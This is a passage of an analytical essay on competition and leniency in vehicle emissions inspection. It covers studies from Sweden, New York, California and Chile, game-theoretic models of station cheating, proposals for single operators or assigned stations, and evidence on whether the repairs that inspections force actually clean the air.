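A test-only station has a reason to err in the other direction too. If a retest brings in more than it costs, each failure is profitable as long as the owner comes back. Habte and Holm's theoretical model is built on this trade-off. Identical stations stand at equal distances around a circle, and owners choose by price, travel and the risk of paying for a retest. A station that fails fewer cars attracts more customers but earns less from retests. The balance between the two gives

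failure rate = t ÷ (n × r) − (p − c) ÷ (r − w)

where n is the number of stations, t the cost of travelling all the way round the circle, p and c the price and cost of an inspection, and r and w the price and cost of a retest. Suppose that a station makes 20 kronor on an inspection, that a retest costs the owner 200 kronor and the station 100, and that t is 300 kronor. With three stations the failure rate is 0.5 − 0.2, or 30 per cent. A fourth station lowers it to 17.5 per cent.

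The model leaves out the condition of the cars and the risk of getting caught. The fourth station makes inspection worse if 40 per cent of the cars are defective, because more bad cars pass, but better if only 10 per cent are, because fewer sound cars fail. A higher pass rate in a competitive area could therefore mean that competition had ended needless failures.

Habte and Holm checked for needless failures by separating out stations with no rivals, which could most easily fail cars for the money. The effect of competition remained, and the fixed-effects estimate grew. This is evidence against needless failures by local monopolies, though a station with one distant rival might also be tempted.

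Price trends also suggest that retest fees weren't causing failures. The Swedish auditors found that the average retest price rose by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2019, while consumer prices rose by 10 per cent. If the fees had been causing failures, the failure rate should have risen too. It fell from 29 to 24 per cent, although newer cars and rule changes may have contributed. The high pass rate on retests, 92 per cent in Habte and Holm's data, doesn't help to settle the question, because a car will normally pass whether the owner has fixed a real fault or there was never one to fix.

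California's roadside data are more informative. Cars that later failed at test-only stations averaged 211 ppm of hydrocarbons at the roadside, compared with 161 ppm for cars that later failed at test-and-repair stations. If test-only stations had been failing many clean cars, the average for the cars they failed should have been lower. The state was sending high emitters to test-only stations, which raised that average, but there was a smaller gap in the same direction among the newest models in the study.

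An authority could remove the temptation by cutting the retest fee to what a retest costs. In Habte and Holm's model, this would also remove the station's only commercial reason to fail any car, and the failure rate would drop to zero. Only fear of the regulator would then keep stations strict.

### When the ban is worth imposing

The case for the ban is strongest where owners have reason to fear that garages will invent faults to repair, or where nobody else checks whether repairs work. But a ban is inconvenient for owners. Most owners in the California market Hubbard studied returned to the same firm for the retest, and a ban would have forced those who had their repairs done there to make extra trips.

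The rule also has to cover referrals, because a test-only station could send owners to a partner for repairs and take a share of the income. The California Health and Safety Code forbids test-only stations from referring owners to any repairer in which they have a financial interest, and requires the state to provide a list of licensed repairers.

Even a ban without loopholes doesn't stop a car owner from paying the inspector in cash or taking the next inspection elsewhere. Chile bars its inspectors from repair work too, and many readings there still fall just under the limit. An authority that imposes a ban should therefore still supervise the stations, and it should give whoever visits them access to their failure rates from the start, which Swedac did not have.

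## How the number of competitors changes pass rates

Vehicle owners can take their next inspection elsewhere only if another station is within reach. An authority might therefore reduce leniency by licensing fewer stations, though some owners would have to travel further. How much this would help depends on how much each extra competitor raises the pass rate, and estimates differ widely. In New York, one more nearby rival is associated with an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point. In Chile, pass rates for emissions tests rose by 5 percentage points when the government let another firm in.

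### Rivals within two blocks

Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million onboard diagnostic tests that New York's 11,423 licensed stations carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. For each station, the researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average station had 1.6 competitors that close, but nearly half had none.

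The researchers then compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for mileage, model year and part of the state. Each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. At the average pass rate of 93 per cent, 7,000 of every 100,000 cars fail. One more competitor would reduce that by 89, or about one failure in 80.

The first rival seems to matter most. Its effect was about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until the fifth or sixth rival. Bennett and colleagues found a positive effect at every radius they tried from 0.1 to 1 mile, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.2 miles, though the effect was weaker at larger radii.

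They calculate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 2 per cent of the roughly two million failures that stations recorded. They also say these passes added as much pollution as an extra million cars, which is much too high. That estimate assumes that every wrongly passed car emits 20 times the average, like the dirtiest 1 per cent on the road, and it adds up four years of tests as if all the cars were driving at once. If ten thousand cars were wrongly passed each year and each emitted ten times the average, they would pollute as much as 100,000 ordinary cars.

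Bennett and colleagues checked whether stations in crowded areas might have high pass rates for reasons unrelated to competition, such as nearby mechanics teaching each other tricks. They looked at 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities. These stations have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more vehicles when other stations were nearby.

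The check on fleet stations suggests that the controls missed some differences between crowded and quiet areas. If they had removed them all, the number of neighbouring stations would not have affected fleet stations' pass rate. Instead, the rate fell by 0.8 points for each neighbour, about nine times the effect at public stations and in the opposite direction. Perhaps fleet vehicles in dense areas get heavier use. If cars at public stations in dense areas are also in worse condition, the estimate of 0.089 points is too low, but we can't tell from these data. Bennett and colleagues say that their results can't be definitively read as cause and effect.

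### Older cars and newer stations

The small average hides large differences between cars and between stations.

| New York tests | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | 0.00 |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
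| Luxury makes | −0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |

All of these cars took the plug-in test, but it was easier to cheat with the older ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored trouble codes and turn off its warning lamp by using a diagnostic tool or disconnecting the battery. This also resets the car's *readiness indicators*, which show whether the computer has checked each part of the emissions system and are set again only after a good deal of driving. New York let cars from 1996–2000 take the test with two indicators unset, but allowed newer cars only one.

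Bennett and colleagues cite tests at the University of California, Riverside, in which half of the failing cars could pass after a reset if the rules allowed two unset indicators, and half as many could pass if the rules allowed only one. In New York, pass rates rose with every model year except 2001, the first under the stricter one-indicator rule, for which they dropped sharply.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that code clearing explains the link between competition and pass rates. They may be right, but they compare all cars from before 2001 with all later ones, not just the 2000 and 2001 models. The older cars would have failed more often under any rule, so their owners had more to gain from a lenient station. Competition also has a larger effect on older cars in Chile, where stations measure tailpipe emissions.

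New stations are under pressure to find customers quickly. Of those that opened during the study, 40 per cent stopped inspecting within a year and another 34 per cent in the second. Each rival raised pass rates at new stations about four times as much as at established ones. But a new station with no rival nearby had a pass rate almost 1 percentage point lower than an established one, and by the figures in the table it would need four or five rivals to catch up. In Sweden, too, new stations had lower pass rates than old ones. An authority short of auditors should therefore look first at new stations in areas with many rivals, rather than at every new station.

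Owners of luxury cars were less likely than others to switch stations when they had a choice, which may be why competition did not raise their cars' pass rates. Across all cars, a failure made the owner 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year. Bennett and colleagues also found that stations with more rivals were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

The effect of a nearby rival on pass rates looks larger in California. Barahona and colleagues report Hubbard's 1998 finding that stations passed 78.4 per cent of cars when they had no rival in the same nine-digit ZIP code and 80.2 per cent when they had at least one. The failure rate was therefore about one-twelfth lower at stations with a rival. Nine-digit ZIP codes cover tiny areas, and California has more than 3.4 million of them, or about one for every dozen residents. A station without a rival in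 its own code could easily have one across the street.

### Thirteen Chilean markets get another firm

In New York and California, owners choose where to open a station and may pick places where cars are unusually clean or dirty. In Chile, the transport ministry decides how many firms serve each town. Stations there can't offer discounts, advertise or do any other business, so they have few honest ways to attract customers.

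Barahona and colleagues treated towns less than two kilometres apart as a single market and left out Santiago. Between 2015 and 2024, the ministry added at least one competitor in 13 markets, mostly because the number of vehicles had grown. The researchers compared these with 49 markets where the ministry added none. They used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old and followed each vehicle by its number plate, which stays with it for life.

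Their equation has this form:

chance of passing = car + station + month + age of car in that year + station's own trend + effect of the new firm in each quarter

The "car" term compares each car with itself, so the result does not depend on which cars come to the station. A rival's opening should not change the chance that the same 1999 Hyundai passes at the same station, once the equation accounts for the car's age and the other listed factors. The main estimates cover only first inspections at stations that were already open when the rival arrived.

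The pass rate for emissions tests at these stations had been about 90 per cent a year before the rival opened. It rose by 5 points, so stations rejected half as many cars. The pass rate for safety checks also rose by about 5 points, and the rate for the whole inspection by nearly 10. The average inspection became 26 per cent shorter, falling from 25 minutes to about 18 or 19.

Pass rates began to rise about two quarters before the rival opened and levelled off roughly a year afterwards. The existing station has a good reason to become more lenient before the opening, because it knows a rival is coming and the winning bidder has up to two years to start work. Most cars need one inspection a year, so a customer's last visit before the opening will usually fall in the preceding twelve months, and a station that wants the customer to remember an easy pass has to provide it then. Without such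 a reason, a rise that began before the opening would normally suggest that something other than the rival had caused it.

About a fifth of the cars in these markets switched to the new firm at least once. Their chances of passing rose about as much as those of cars that never switched, so the new firms seem to have been about as lenient as the existing ones.

### Why the American effects are so much smaller

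A rise of 5 points is more than 50 times the New York figure. Barahona and colleagues attribute the gap to how much competition each market already had. They theorize that stations become lenient as soon as they have one real rival, and that further rivals add little because most stations are already lenient. A New York station with no neighbour within two blocks still has many rivals a short drive away, so it isn't a monopoly in the Chilean sense. On this view, the American studies measure the effect of slightly more competition in an already crowded market.

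They tested the explanation by applying the New York method to Santiago, where ten firms ran 43 stations in 2023. They counted each station's rivals within 1, 2 and 3 kilometres, because almost none would have been within 0.2 miles. The effect was positive but not statistically significant at 1 kilometre, and they found no effect at 2 or 3 kilometres.

This fits their explanation but hardly tests it. The Santiago estimates rule out only effects larger than 3 percentage points per rival, which is more than 30 times New York's 0.089 points. The results are equally compatible with no effect, an effect the size of New York's, and one ten times as large.

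Part of the gap has a simpler cause, which is that the two headline figures cover different cars. The Chilean 5 points apply to vehicles at least ten years old, while the average car in the New York data was six or seven. Barahona and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each age group:

| Firms in the market | Cars up to 5 years old | 5 to 10 | 10 to 15 | 15 to 20 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
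| Two firms | +0.54 | +1.21 | +2.41 | +5.98 | +5.62 |
| Three firms | +0.67 | +1.55 | +2.74 | +6.76 | +6.82 |
| Four or more firms | +0.61 | +1.84 | +3.79 | +9.11 | +9.51 |

The figures are percentage points above the pass rate in a market with one firm. In Chile, a second firm adds 1.21 points for cars about as old as New York's. In New York, the first nearby rival adds about three times 0.089, or 0.27 points, so the Chilean effect is four or five times as large rather than 50. Rivals beyond the two-block circle could plausibly explain the remaining difference.

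### Two towns with a second firm

The table also seems to show that most of the increase in pass rates comes with the second firm. The pass rate for cars 15 to 20 years old rises by almost 6 points with a second firm and by less than 1 more with a third. If so, a licensing authority would achieve little by reducing a town from four firms to two, and inspections would stay strict only where there is a single firm.

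But the "two firms" row is based on only two of the 13 markets, Los Andes and Vallenar, which started with one firm. Of the other 11, nine already had two firms and two had three. The estimates compare each station with itself, so the effect of a second firm can be measured only at stations that went from no rivals to one.

In Vallenar, a small, isolated town about 340 miles north of Santiago, the only station's pass rate rose sharply after a rival opened in March 2017, and the two stations settled at a similar, higher level. The rise is visible in the weekly figures without statistical adjustment, but in a single town, a change of manager or a new machine could have produced much the same pattern.

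The table is also hard to reconcile with the average rise of 5 points across all 13 markets. If a third firm adds as little as the table suggests, the nine markets that already had two firms should have seen only small increases. Even with the largest effect for any age group at every step, the average across the 13 markets is about 2.4 points. Giving busy markets more weight would probably lower that average further, because they tend to have more firms. So either the third firm matters more than the table suggests, or the 5-point average is too high.

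An authority can more safely conclude that adding a firm to a market with only a few raises pass rates. The evidence that adding a second firm does far more harm than adding a third is much weaker.

### Measuring against each station's trend

The estimated size of the effect also depends on how Barahona and colleagues treat gradual changes at each station. Their main estimates include a separate straight-line trend for each station, in case its machines wear out or local conditions change. Without these trends, the estimated effect is smaller and much less precise.

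Suppose a station's pass rate falls from 92 to 90 per cent in the two years before a rival opens, then stays at 90 for the next two years. A simple before-and-after comparison shows no increase. If we instead project the earlier decline forward, we would expect a rate of 88 per cent by the end, so we would estimate that the rival raised the rate by 2 points. That estimate is correct only if the decline would have continued without the rival.

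There is a reasonable case for including the trends, because over ten years a worn machine or a slow change in the local fleet could hide a real effect. Two newer methods for studying changes that happen in different places at different times also gave results close to 5 points. I would still treat 5 points as the upper part of a range, because the estimate shrinks when one debatable adjustment is removed, which makes it less certain than its published margin of error suggests.

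### Too much pollution from too few cars

If stations pass more dirty cars, the air should get worse. Barahona and colleagues checked this using hourly readings of fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. They left out southern Chile, where wood stoves produce most of these particles. That left 17 markets, seven of which had gained a firm. They also added Santiago to the comparison group. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 per cent in the seven markets.

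Vehicles would have to be a very large source of pollution for this to be true. By the researchers' own calculation, competition has raised vehicle emissions in Santiago, the most competitive market, by 31.3 per cent compared with what they would be under a single firm. For an increase of that size to raise total fine-particle pollution by 20 per cent, vehicles would have to produce 64 per cent of it, leaving 36 per cent for all other sources, such as factories, heating and dust. Most of the seven markets went from two firms to three or more, so their vehicle emissions should have risen by less than Santiago's, and vehicles would have to produce an even larger share of the pollution.

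The timing is also odd. Only about a quarter of owners have their cars inspected in any three-month period, so dirty cars should accumulate on the roads over at least a year and stay there for as long as stations remain lenient. But the measured rise was already statistically significant one quarter before the new firm opened, and it had faded towards zero after two years, although pass rates were still high. The ministry added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, so heavier traffic may explain some of the increase. There was no detectable jump in inspections when the new firms opened, which is evidence against a sudden surge in traffic but doesn't rule out other local changes.

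*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), a later version of the study, still describes the reduction in vehicle emissions under a single firm as permanent, but the air readings don't support a permanent reduction.

The researchers also followed cars in towns with one station. A car that had failed was 12 percentage points more likely to pass its next annual inspection and still about 4 points more likely to pass four inspections later. The researchers take this as evidence that failing a car leads to lasting repairs.

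The method would produce this pattern even if nobody repaired anything, because it compares each car with its own average. If a car has nine annual inspections and fails only the fifth, by chance, it passes the inspection after its failure, but one of its inspections after a pass is the failure, so failing appears to help a car pass the next time. If every car had nine inspections, about as many as the data cover, random results would produce a gain of 12.5 points at the next inspection and 5 points four inspections later. The reported figures are almost exactly the same, so they can't show whether the repairs lasted.

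Evidence from California suggests a smaller effect on air quality. Sanders and Sandler (2017), in *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs Over Time*, used records from 1998 to 2012 to test whether a county's air improved on days when more cars passed a retest after repairs. It improved when the cars were from before 1985, but Barahona and colleagues report that the effect did not extend to newer models. The study tested for an immediate improvement, so it could miss a small one that builds up over time, but it still makes a 20 per cent change in Chile harder to believe.

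### Was the single station right?

The claim that competition makes stations pass cars that should fail assumes that a station without rivals gets the result right. The Chilean study has no independent tester, such as California's roadside officials, to check this assumption.

Barahona and colleagues acknowledge that a single station could also be lenient, because a worker might pass a failing car for a bribe without the owner knowing. If so, more than 10 per cent of the older cars should have failed, and the study understates how many bad cars pass in competitive markets.

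A station with no competitors could also be too harsh. It has little to gain from failing sound cars on purpose, since it can't sell repairs and charges at most a small fee for a retest. But it also loses nothing by being careless, and a clean car may fail if, for example, the station doesn't warm up a cold engine. A rival might make the station more careful, in which case some of the extra passes would be correct. The shorter inspections are evidence against this, because careful inspections usually take longer, but they could reflect quicker service as well as skipped checks.

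Traffic accidents are another way to test whether the extra passes were wrong, at least for the safety part of the inspection. The researchers took police reports from 2015 to 2024 and used number plates to link about three-quarters of the accident records to the station that had last inspected the vehicle. They found no clear change in the number of vehicles in accidents after a new firm opened, or in how often a market had an accident involving mechanical failure, serious injury or death.

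They suggest that owners learn about a fault even when the station passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. But the same result would appear if the cars that used to fail had not been dangerous, or if the effect were too small to detect. The second explanation is quite likely, because most accidents have nothing to do with a car's condition, and three of the four measures record only whether a market had at least one such accident in a given week.

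An authority licensing another station can better judge why the existing station's pass rate changes by testing cars at the roadside before and after the new station opens. If the existing station starts passing dirty cars, more of the cars it recently inspected will fail at the roadside. If it has only stopped failing clean cars, the roadside failure rate will stay the same.

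## One operator, assigned stations or no inspection

If a new rival makes inspectors lenient, one remedy is for each town to give all its inspections to a single firm, as Barahona and colleagues recommend. Firms would still compete, but only by bidding for the exclusive right to serve a town for a fixed term. Edwin Chadwick proposed much the same for public transport in London and Paris in 1859.

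The recommendation is based partly on the Chilean pass rates and partly on a small game between two stations, in which both can end up cheating even though both would earn more if neither did.

### Two stations and a queue

A town has l inspection lanes, divided equally between two stations. Both charge the same capped price, which leaves a profit of p on each car. In the game, each station either tests honestly or cheats by passing every car. Cheating costs the station c per car, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty.

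Owners know which station cheats. A guaranteed pass saves an owner θ, the expected repair bill defined at the start. Across owners, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Owners also dislike queues, so if a lane serves a share q of the town's cars, each of its customers loses g × q from waiting.

Take p = 0.8, l = 2 and g = 1, so that each station has one lane. If only one station cheats, the owners of dirty cars go there, and the owners of clean cars prefer the shorter queue at the honest one. The dividing line falls at θ = 1/3. An owner at that point loses 1/3 in waiting at the honest station. At the other station the owner loses 2/3 in waiting but saves 1/3 on repairs, which comes to the same thing. The honest station therefore keeps a third of the cars, and the stations' profits are:

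both honest: p ÷ 2 = 0.4 each

both cheat: (p − c) ÷ 2 each

one cheats: (p − c) × 2/3 for the cheat, p × 1/3 = 0.267 for the honest station

If the rival is honest, cheating pays only when (0.8 − c) × 2/3 is more than 0.4, which means c below 0.2. If the rival cheats, joining in pays when (0.8 − c) ÷ 2 is more than 0.267, which means c below 0.267. In general:

both can stay honest if c is above pl ÷ (2l + 4g)

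both can cheat if c is below pl ÷ (l + 4g)

When c is between 0.2 and 0.267, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each station expects the other to do. This table shows one station's profit when c is 0.22.

| | Rival is honest | Rival cheats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| Station cheats | 0.387 | 0.290 | 0.338 |

Each station does best by copying its rival, and each earns more when both are honest (0.4) than when both cheat (0.29). But a station that thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or cheat earns slightly more, on average, by cheating. Cheating has this advantage whenever c is below 2pl ÷ (3l + 8g), or 0.229.

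Barahona and colleagues point out that two firms in this position have a strong incentive to coordinate on honest inspections, even without an explicit agreement. They interpret the rise in Chilean pass rates after a rival arrived as evidence that firms fail to do so.

The example may also make honesty look easier than it is, because the car owners in it hate queues. If g is 0.1 instead of 1, an honest station with a cheating rival keeps only one car in twelve. The expected penalty must then be at least 83 per cent of the profit on each car, instead of 33 per cent, to rule out cheating by both stations.

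### More stations, or only one

Now suppose three stations share the same lanes. The model then works only if p is at most 0.75, because at a higher p a station would gain by undercutting the capped price. It's therefore easier to give the thresholds as a share of p.

| | Two stations | Three stations |
|---|---|---|
| All can stay honest if c is above | 25% of p | 38% of p |
| All can cheat if c is below | 33% of p | 31% of p |

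Honesty is harder to sustain with three stations than with two because a station that cheats alone can take customers from two rivals instead of one. With two stations, cheating raises its share of the cars from 50 to 67 per cent, a gain of a third. With three, its share rises from 33 to 54 per cent, a gain of more than 60 per cent.

Universal cheating also becomes slightly harder to sustain. When two of the three stations cheat, the third can do reasonably well by staying honest, because it avoids the penalty and attracts owners who want a short queue. If c is between 31 and 38 per cent of p, two stations cheat and one stays honest in equilibrium. With very many stations, a few might stay honest even under weak enforcement, but most would cheat.

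A single operator owns every lane. It earns p on each car if it is honest and p − c if it cheats, and it gains no customers by cheating because it already has them all. Any risk of a penalty therefore makes honesty the better choice.

That result depends on owners having no alternative. Chilean owners may use any station in the country, so a strict operator in one town could lose customers to a lenient one an hour away. Owners can also skip the test. The transport ministry estimates that about 10 per cent of vehicles are already driven without a valid inspection, and that share could grow if passing became harder. An authority that appoints a single operator would also have to check that vehicles carry valid stickers.

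The operator's staff may still take bribes. In Barahona and colleagues' game, an honest station is one whose owner works to prevent this. A single operator has some reason to do so, since it gains nothing from its technicians' bribes and could lose the concession over them. But supervising staff costs money, and the operator will spend it only if it thinks the regulator might otherwise discover the bribes. Technicians in Mexico City sold passes for cash, and they would still have been tempted to do so if all 80 centres had merged.

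### Choosing the operator by tender

Chile already chooses its inspection firms by tender. The ministry specifies the municipalities and the number of lanes, and each firm submits a technical plan and one price for all the stations in the concession. The ministry discards plans below a minimum technical score and picks the lowest price among the rest. A firm currently cannot win more than one concession per region in a single tender, even if it bids lowest for several. Under the proposal, the ministry would drop that restriction and award a whole town to one firm.

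Single-operator markets already exist in several countries. In 2023, 38 of the 59 Chilean markets outside Santiago had only one firm. Ireland has a single national operator, and Portugal and most of Spain have one per area. The Inter-American Development Bank has presented Spain's programme as a model, though the World Bank once praised Mexico City's centres too. These examples show that the arrangement is workable, but none of them includes a measurement of leniency.

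Critics might expect prices to rise once a firm no longer has a rival in town. Barahona and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it:

- Firms that expect everyone to cheat after the tender will add the expected penalties to their bids, so an honest market should be cheaper.
- Economic theory favours splitting a contract only when bidders know little about each other's costs. Bidders who know them well can each settle for part of the market at a high price, and inspection technology is standard enough for costs to be common knowledge.
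- Larger contracts have attracted more bidders and lower bids. Bids for stations with four or five lanes were about 4 per cent lower than bids for stations with one or two.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a station that cheats can also save money by hurrying the test. The evidence for the third comes from concessions of ten lanes or fewer, whereas Santiago has 43 stations. That evidence is also about economies of scale, but the real worry is that too few firms will bid again after losing a ten-year contract. The 59 concessions tendered from 2013 to 2024 attracted an average of 2.9 bidders, and at least a tenth attracted only one. An authority could reduce the risk by holding tenders in different towns in different years, so that a firm that loses one can stay in business elsewhere and bid again.

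A firm without rivals might also let its service decline. To check, the researchers used a language model to sort 76,255 reports by the ministry's inspectors into complaints about closed lanes, difficult access, dirt, missing signs and faulty machines. None of these problems became less common when a rival arrived, and complaints about access became slightly more common. The reports don't cover opening hours or how staff treat customers, but they do cover faults a neglectful operator would probably have.

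Inspections got quicker with competition. If that was entirely due to better service, each owner would spend about 16 minutes longer waiting and being tested under a single operator. At the researchers' value of $12 an hour for an owner's time, that is about $3 per inspection.

They have no direct reply to the fear that a single operator would fail sound cars. Chile already removes most of the motive to do so by banning inspection operators from repair work and keeping retest fees low, and a tender could remove the rest by requiring free retests. Owners would still be unable to get a second opinion in their own town. Sanders and Sandler warn that an unusually high failure rate may indicate fraud against customers, so the authority should compare operators across towns and question the strictest as well as the most lenient.

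### Assigning owners to stations

A large city may not want one firm to run all its inspections. It could instead keep several firms and assign each vehicle owner to a station. A station would then gain no customers by being lenient, just as if it had no rivals.

The researchers suggest sending owners to the nearest station. Assigning them at random within a district would mean longer trips, but every station would receive a similar mix of cars, so a station could not attribute an unusually high pass rate to its customers having newer cars. Most of the statistical difficulties in the previous sections arise because owners choose their stations.

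Assignment is inconvenient for owners who have moved house or work on the other side of town. Suppose half of the owners would rather use the other station, and the amounts they would pay to switch are spread evenly between $0 and $8. Those owners lose $4 each on average, so a ban on switching costs an average of $2 per owner across the town. Chilean officials also told the researchers that restricting choice could be unconstitutional unless the government clearly proved a sufficient public benefit.

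Barahona and colleagues propose two ways to restore some choice. In the first, each owner receives an allowance to use one station and may swap it with an owner assigned to another. Because owners can change stations only by swapping, each station always serves the same number of cars, whether or not it cheats. If swapping costs nothing, this works as well as a single operator and leaves owners better off than a ban.

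Swapping takes effort, though, and few people will search for a partner to save a few dollars on a yearly errand, so the government would probably have to run a website that matches owners automatically. Trading could also make bribery worse. If technicians at one station sell passes, owners of the dirtiest cars will buy allowances to be tested there. The regulator might at least notice, because those allowances would become unusually expensive.

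The second proposal is a tax on switching stations. Anyone may switch for a fee, which the government sets high enough that a cheating station attracts too few extra customers for cheating to be worthwhile.

A small tax has no effect on cheating in the model. It stops some owners of dirty cars from moving to the cheating station, but it also stops an equal number of owners from leaving it. With two lanes, and with μ as the most that any owner would pay for convenience alone, the tax starts to reduce the cheat's gain only above

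g ÷ (1 + 2g) − μ

With g = 1 and μ = 0.1, this is 0.233, more than twice what anyone would pay to switch between two honest stations. A tax high enough to discourage cheating would therefore stop all honest switching too, leaving owners no better off than under a ban. The researchers accept that this can happen. A tax that discourages cheating allows some honest switching only if owners mind queues less and care more about which station they use. The researchers suggest making the tax depend on whether the car failed its first test, which would target the owners most likely to be looking for a favour.

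### Do the repairs clean the air?

All these reforms make sense only if inspection is worth doing well. Sanders and Sandler provide the best evidence that it may not be: they found cleaner air in California only after repairs to cars from about 1985 or earlier.

They start from the premise that an inspection reduces pollution only if the car is then repaired or scrapped. California's records don't reliably show repairs, so they counted the cars in each county that failed and later passed a retest, totaled over the previous 90 days. An owner's deadline usually falls on the anniversary of the car's first registration in the state, so the number of retests varies for reasons unrelated to air quality.

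| Effect of 1,000 more retests on the county's air (parts per billion) | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Older cars | −14.4 | −0.7 |
| Newer cars | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Older cars, allowing for station quality | −46.6 | −3.7 |
| Newer cars, allowing for station quality | about zero | about zero |

The measure of a station's quality was whether the cars it passed also passed their next inspection two years later. Retests of older cars at the worst stations did not improve air quality, presumably because many of those cars had not really been repaired. If so, leniency cancels the benefit of inspection for older cars, where that benefit is largest.

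The result for newer cars is less certain. In the simpler version of the analysis, repairing them reduces nitrogen oxides as much as repairing older ones, and the effect disappears only in the version that accounts for station quality. The results also depend on an adjustment for each county's trend. Without it, more retests of older cars are associated with *dirtier* air. The adjustment is reasonable, because counties that scrapped many old cars had both cleaner air and fewer retests, but the raw data alone don't clearly show that repairs reduce pollution.

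Exhaust readings support the main conclusion more directly. A failing 1984 model emits about 14,000 parts per million more carbon monoxide than a passing one. For a 2001 model the difference is about 1,300, so each repair reduces emissions much less.

Sanders and Sandler estimate that the programme's benefits were more than ten times its costs in 2002 but only about twice its costs in 2009. They think the benefits have probably since fallen below the costs, as old cars disappeared. The costs are $20 per inspection, 20 minutes of the owner's time and the repairs.

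Sanders and Sandler count only infant deaths in the benefits, leaving out illness and the deaths of anyone over the age of one. They also leave out the benefit of owners keeping their cars in better condition because an inspection is coming. Newer cars that arrive from other states emit up to 20 per cent more than similar Californian cars, which suggests that this effect is real. Singer and Wenzel did include repairs made before the inspection when they estimated the benefits for around 1999 in *Estimated Emission Reductions from California's Enhanced Smog Check Program*. The state now counts about 580,000 such repairs in two years, so the omission could be large. But Sanders and Sandler also combine studies that attribute the same infant deaths to different pollutants, which inflates the benefits. They warn that their totals could be well off in either direction and put more trust in the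 downward trend.

Repairs may also wear off before the next inspection, according to work by Mérel and co-authors (2014) that Sanders and Sandler cite. If a repair's effect faded steadily to nothing over two years, the programme would achieve only half of the reduction measured at the retest. The Phoenix cars that failed, passed and failed again two years later also suggest that repairs wear off.

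### Chile's benefits and costs

Barahona and colleagues judge Chile much more favourably. They start from a published estimate that emissions from a typical vehicle in Santiago cause 7.1 cents of harm per mile, then calculate how that harm would change under other arrangements. The table gives their figures per vehicle per year.

| Santiago | Harm from emissions | Cost of inspections and repairs |
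|---|---|---|
| No inspection | $1,146.40 | $0 |
| Competing firms, as now | $967.90 | $49.80 |
| One operator | $737.30 | $69.20 |

The cost column includes $20 for the inspection, $21 to $24 for the owner's time, $2 for administration and an average of $350 for each repair. Dividing the harm avoided by the cost gives

as now: (1,146.40 − 967.90) ÷ 49.80 = 3.6

one operator: (1,146.40 − 737.30) ÷ 69.20 = 5.9

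Moving from competing firms to one operator looks even better on its own, adding $230.60 in benefits and $19.40 in costs. In the rest of the country, where many towns already have one firm, the ratio of benefits to costs is 2.6 now and would be 3.3 with one operator everywhere.

The previous section gave reasons to think that the researchers overstate how much competition raises pass rates. But if the true effect were half as large, a single operator would produce roughly half the extra benefit and require roughly half the extra repairs, so the change would still look worthwhile.

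How much cleaner each repaired car becomes matters more. The cost figures imply that a single operator in Santiago would fail roughly 4 more cars in every 100. Each of those repairs would have to prevent about $5,400 of harm a year for the average benefit to be $230.60 per vehicle, while the average vehicle causes $968. Some very dirty cars may cause that much, but the calculation makes two generous assumptions. The first is that a failed car's hydrocarbon reading is typical of that car, although some cars fail because they were tested on a bad day. The second is that every failed car becomes as clean as the average passing car of its age and stays that way.

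The present programme would still break even in Santiago if the true benefits were a little over a quarter of the estimate. But the Chilean figures come from readings taken at stations, while the Californian study looked for a change in air quality and found almost none from newer cars. For a fleet of modern cars, the Californian result is the better guide. A city with many old cars has a stronger case for inspection, though Oliva judged even a stricter programme in Mexico City not to be cost-effective.

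### Measuring exhaust from the roadside

Governments could also look for dirty cars without inspecting every car. *The Smog-Reduction Road* (Klein and Koskenoja, 1996), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes replacing California's inspections with remote sensing. A sensor shines an infrared beam across the road and calculates the concentration of pollutants in a passing car's exhaust from how much of the beam it absorbs. A camera photographs the number plate, and the state would fine the owners of the dirtiest cars.

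Remote sensing removes the relationship that makes inspectors lenient, since the sensor has no customers. Drivers also can't prepare for it. Klein and Koskenoja observe that under biennial inspection, a car has to be clean on only one day in 730. Most owners would never have to do anything, because a tenth of the cars produced more than half of the carbon monoxide.

With the limit set at 4 per cent carbon monoxide, a single reading would miss 66 per cent of dirty cars and wrongly flag 0.64 per cent of clean ones. But a reading cost only about 75 cents, so the state could take many of each car. If it fined any car that exceeded the limit on at least two of ten readings, and the readings were independent, it would catch 90 per cent of dirty cars and wrongly fine about one clean car in 560, at a cost of about $7.50 per car.

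In practice, readings of the same car would not be fully independent. A clean car that drives past the same sensor every morning with a cold engine could fail repeatedly, so the state would have to choose its sites carefully. The evidence is thirty years old and covers carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but not nitrogen oxides. Modern cars emit so much less that a useful limit would have to be far below 4 per cent, where errors matter more. The claim that remote sensing would cost a fifth as much as California's inspections dates from the same period and comes from the proposal's advocates.

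Remote sensing could bring lenient stations back if the state required each fined owner to produce a certificate of repair. Klein and Koskenoja would instead let owners cut the car's emissions however they like, and later readings could show whether they had.

### States that are ending inspections

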